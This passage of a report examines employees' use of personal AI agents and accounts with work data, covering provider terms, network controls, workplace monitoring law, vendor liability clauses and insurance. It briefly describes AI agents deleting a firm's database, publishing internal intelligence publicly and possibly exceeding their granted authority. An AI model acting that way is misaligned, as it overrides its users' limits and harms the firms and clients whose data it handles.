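It is hard to tell whether the bans worked. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use kept growing despite the warnings, and Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports that by April OpenClaw claimed more than three million users worldwide. But a worldwide total does not show whether Kakao's staff obeyed. Lin (2026), announcing a version of OpenClaw meant to overcome the bans, writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default and that deployment of always-running agents remains limited. This suggests that bans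 hold back official projects, though not necessarily secret use.

### Anthropic's limit on outside agents

Providers can also restrict the use of personal subscriptions with other developers' agents. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit automated access to its services unless the user has an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw and moved this use to pay-as-you-go billing. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher.

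Anthropic wanted to control its computing costs, and it soon changed its policy. In May it announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). It paused that plan on 15 June. Third-party apps kept drawing on the ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*.

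Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still prohibits outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or routing requests through subscribers' accounts. It is therefore unclear which outside apps a subscriber may use, and an employer can't rely on Anthropic to keep OpenClaw away from company data.

The limit can also change which contract applies. An employee who switches from her Pro login to an API key comes under Anthropic's commercial terms. But if she opened the API account for herself, her employer still has no contract with Anthropic.

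### Accounts opened with a work address

Anthropic and OpenAI can sometimes bring a personal account under the employer's control after the employee has opened it. If the account was opened with a work email address, OpenAI may add it to the employer's business account, and the administrator can then read its content, restrict it or remove the employee's access. Anthropic has a similar clause on such accounts.

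According to Bai (2023), in *OpenAI enables transfer of control of non-European accounts to their employer*, OpenAI began letting employers take control of employees' accounts outside Europe in December 2023. Its privacy policy, quoted by ConductAtlas, also lets it tell an employer that an employee has an account under a company email address. Both providers promise to notify the employee before they hand over control, unless the employer has already told the employee that it may monitor and control the account.

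Suppose the account manager opened ChatGPT Plus with her work email address. If OpenAI transfers the account to her employer, the employer can recover the client data without suing her. The employer may also get her questions about a fertility treatment, because OpenAI transfers the whole account.

If she had signed up with a private Gmail address, neither clause would apply, even if she later connected the account to her work mailbox. The clauses depend on the address used to open the account, not on the data in it, so an employee who wants to hide her use can avoid them without any technical skill. Neither clause gives the employer a right to insist on a transfer.

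### Networks that admit only company accounts

An employer can also try to block personal accounts while leaving the AI service available. Security staff call this a tenant restriction, where a tenant is one customer's separate area in a cloud service. Microsoft and Google have long supported it for their office software, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer versions to enterprise customers.

When an employee opens Claude at work, her employer's web gateway decrypts the request, adds a line identifying the company's account, encrypts it again and sends it to Anthropic. Anthropic refuses access if that line does not match the account she is using, so she can use the company's Claude account but not her own.

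The rule works only if the employee's traffic passes through the gateway. Like Eindhoven's website block, it doesn't cover personal phones or agents already connected to a work mailbox, so employers also need to block unapproved apps in the mailbox and shared drive settings.

OpenAI offers Enterprise customers a simpler control that stops staff from switching between work and personal accounts without signing out. This may prevent accidental use of a personal account, but staff can still log in to their personal accounts separately.

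### What monitoring costs employees

These controls let employers see a good deal of their employees' private lives. A gateway that decrypts AI traffic could record an employee's question about depression as well as a client's price list. With a managed account, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to read, export and retain prompts, uploaded files, conversation history, and sign-in and device information. The organisation can also choose to share the data with OpenAI to improve OpenAI's models.

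Harmonic Security's monitoring showed that private use of company accounts is common. OpenAI advises people to use a personal account for anything they don't want their employer to administer, but this is harder during the working day if the employer blocks personal accounts on its network.

European employers that ban private use still face limits on reading what staff write. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer monitored an engineer's work messaging account and dismissed him for private use, which its rules forbade. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not protected his privacy properly. Among other things, they had not established whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method.

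Employers can often use a less intrusive method for agents. A list of the outside apps connected to work mailboxes shows that the account manager has linked Claude, without revealing her chats. The employer can then revoke the connection and ask her about it. The employer may need to see the relevant conversations after a leak, but that is easier to justify than reading everyone's chats all year.

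In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology capable of monitoring staff. This can make personal accounts easier to introduce than business ones. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts. The company could not see what employees did in those accounts, so the works council could not object on monitoring grounds. This lack of oversight, which troubles data protection authorities, helped the employer in the dispute.

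### Microsoft's personal Copilot policy

Microsoft has tried to separate who pays for the AI from whose rules govern the data. In October 2025 it announced that people with a Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium subscription could use its Copilot assistant on work files, even if their employer had not bought them a Copilot licence. *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work* (Baroudi, 2025) presents this as a safer alternative to other personal AI tools.

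If an employee is signed in to Word with both her work and personal accounts and opens a company document with the work account, her personal subscription only gives her access to Copilot. Microsoft then acts as a data processor for her employer under their existing data protection agreement. It does not train its foundation models on the content, and the employer's retention rules and audit logs apply to her use of Copilot.

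This closes the contractual gap because the employer is already Microsoft's customer. Anthropic and OpenAI could not do the same for an employer that has no contract with them. Microsoft's arrangement works only when the employee opens the file with her work identity, because Microsoft's *Multiple account access* bases data protection on the identity used to open it. If she emails a spreadsheet to herself and opens it with her private account, her employer's protections should no longer apply.

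Copilot has narrower access in this arrangement than Claude has with a connected mailbox. It cannot search the company's files or answer questions about documents other than the one that is open. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, users can generate drafts from other documents that they select and have permission to open, so an employer can't assume that each request involves a single file. Baroudi, by contrast, writes that Copilot can only interact with the open document.

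Microsoft turned the feature on by default for business customers but keeps it off for US government ones. Administrators can disable it for everyone or for particular groups. In the comments on Baroudi's post, several administrators objected that Microsoft should have asked first. Two also raised concerns that data protection terms don't address. One had disabled the feature almost immediately, partly because it put pressure on staff to spend their own money to keep up with colleagues, and another expected employees to ask their employer to pay for the licences.

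### What a business account leaves open

Buying business accounts is the most direct way to get a data processing agreement, keep company data out of training by default and give the employer more control over deletion and logs. But some employees who have approved tools still use personal accounts, as Gartner's survey showed. The contract may also cover less of an agent's work than the buyer expects.

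When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, the audit logs and compliance exports of its business plans did not record the agent's activity. Anthropic told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed such records. Enterprise customers can now at least retrieve Cowork's local history. Before giving an agent access to client files, a company should run a test task and check whether its logs show which files the agent opened and changed.

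The healthcare terms for Claude Code have similar gaps. A hospital that uses Anthropic's HIPAA configuration has a business associate agreement for Claude Code on its programmers' computers, but the configuration excludes cloud sessions and the mobile app. A programmer who starts a task on her computer and continues it on her phone may move patient data outside the agreement without leaving her business account.

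Business contracts also leave most of the cost of mistakes with the customer. In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Barry quotes Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge, who advises buyers to negotiate an accuracy warranty for their particular use, a partial indemnity for serious errors and a duty to disclose known problems. Large banks have the bargaining power to ask for these terms, though Barry reports that most don't use it. A firm buying 40 seats online will usually have to accept the standard terms.

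### Other suppliers' clauses on agents

Companies whose services an agent uses have also begun to protect themselves. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes new clauses from several suppliers. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but some of the wording is broad.

Docker, which makes tools for software developers, disclaims liability in its Subscription Service Agreement for anything an AI agent does or fails to do. According to PromptArmor, this applies "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", and the customer must defend Docker against third-party claims. If the clause covers outside agents as well as Docker's own, an employer could have to indemnify Docker for an agent that an engineer used at work without permission.

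The Terms of Use of Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, allow some agents but require them to identify themselves and to answer truthfully if asked whether they are human. The terms hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". If a bookkeeper lets her personal agent log in to her firm's bank account and it pays the same invoice twice, Chase could rely on this clause if the clause covers the firm's account. The firm could argue that the bookkeeper, not the firm, deployed the agent.

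PromptArmor's headline doesn't apply to every supplier on its list. By its own account, Splunk, which makes software for analysing computer logs, remains liable for defects in its AI features and for gross negligence. Its customers must review and approve what the agent does, and they appear to owe Splunk an indemnity if they fail to supervise the agent properly.

Contract terms on confidentiality can matter as much as terms on mistakes. Predictive Index, which sells tools for assessing job applicants and staff, warns that its AI may reveal a customer's prompts to someone else and that complete deletion may not be technically feasible. Even an employer that pays for this service gets little contractual protection against a leak.

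### AI exclusions in general liability policies

General liability insurance covers claims that a business injured someone, damaged their property or harmed them in certain other ways, such as by defamation. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all these harms if they arise out of generative AI. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes systems that create text or code, so it would normally apply to an agent built on a language model.

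The exclusions apply only if the insurer adds them to a policy. They would matter if an agent told a firm's clients that a competitor was insolvent and the competitor sued for defamation. They make less difference for leaks and deleted databases, because the standard US policy already says electronic data is not tangible property, and many insurers also attach an older exclusion for disclosing confidential or personal information.

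Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay if an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer assesses the tool before setting the terms. An employer can't submit an agent for assessment if it doesn't know employees are using it, so this cover suits approved business systems better than shadow AI.

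### Whether cyber insurance pays for an unapproved agent

Cyber insurance is usually the most relevant policy for a data leak or deletion. Cover normally still applies if an employee broke company rules, because insurers expect staff to make mistakes. But policies differ in which events and whose computers they cover.

| What happens | General liability policy | Cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent emails customer data to the wrong person | Often excludes the claim | Usually pays if it covers accidental disclosure |
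| An agent deletes the firm's own database | Doesn't pay for the firm's own loss | May pay if it covers accidents as well as attacks |
| An agent defames a competitor | May pay, unless the insurer added the AI exclusion | May pay if it includes liability for published content |
| Hackers steal chats from an employee's Claude Pro account | Often excludes the claim | Uncertain, because the firm has no contract with Anthropic |

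The second row depends on how the policy defines a security failure. A policy that covers only unauthorised access might not pay if an agent deletes a database with a valid token, because the agent has not broken in. The engineer's firm spent $10,000 restoring its database and lost $40,000 in subscriptions. If its policy covered accidental system failures with a $25,000 deductible, the firm could recover at most $25,000, and possibly less, because many policies do not pay for the first hours of an interruption.

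The difficulty in the last row is that the firm has no contract with the supplier. Many policies cover an outside supplier's computers only if the supplier works for the insured firm under a written agreement, and a personal subscription does not meet that condition. The firm might still have cover for claims by its customers if the policy protects their data wherever it is held.

A firm can also lose its cover if it gives wrong answers on the insurance application. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, for allegedly overstating its use of multi-factor authentication. The two agreed to void the policy from its start date. If an insurer asks whether a firm controls its employees' AI tools, the firm should not answer yes merely because it has a written ban.

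No court appears to have decided whether a cyber policy covers harm caused by an AI agent that an employee used without permission. Khater predicts that insurers will force change by demanding evidence that AI providers share the risk with their customers. That would help firms with business accounts.

### Whether to permit personal agents

One argument for permitting personal tools is that many employees use them anyway. Goyal (2026), in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, argues that bans increase an organisation's security risks. If an employee fears dismissal for connecting Claude to her mailbox, she may hide a misdirected email instead of reporting it, and her employer may then miss its deadline for notifying a regulator. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* (2026) favours supervised use, with logging, access controls and a person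 clearly responsible for it.

The case for prohibition is that harm can occur even when an agent works as intended. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an OpenClaw agent that apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal intelligence platform. The agent found relevant material, credited the source correctly and published a well-structured assessment on Olejnik's public website. It treated the internal material like any other source, so nobody had to hack the agent for the information to get out.

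The main difficulty with supervised use is that the employer can't see the employee's personal account. It can require staff to register their personal agents, but it would still depend on each employee for the logs. That may be acceptable for drafting a public job advertisement, but not for handling patient records or child protection files, where the employer must be able to control and account for access.

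Microsoft's policy avoids this problem by keeping the work data under the employer's controls. With OpenClaw Enterprise, the organisation instead runs the agent on its own infrastructure, with permissions and audit records. The project began at OpenAI, which later donated it to the independent OpenClaw Foundation. In September 2026, Lin considered it ready for internal pilots, with a full release due later in the year. The organisation would still need a suitable contract with any outside company that supplied the model.

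For most employers, a ban on connecting personal agents to work mailboxes and shared drives is more practical than a ban on all personal AI use. They can enforce much of the narrower ban by blocking unapproved apps, without reading anyone's chats. It would also help to promise not to dismiss staff for using the wrong account if they report an accident promptly. The promise should exclude deliberate misuse, or the employer may struggle to convince a regulator that it takes its own ban seriously.
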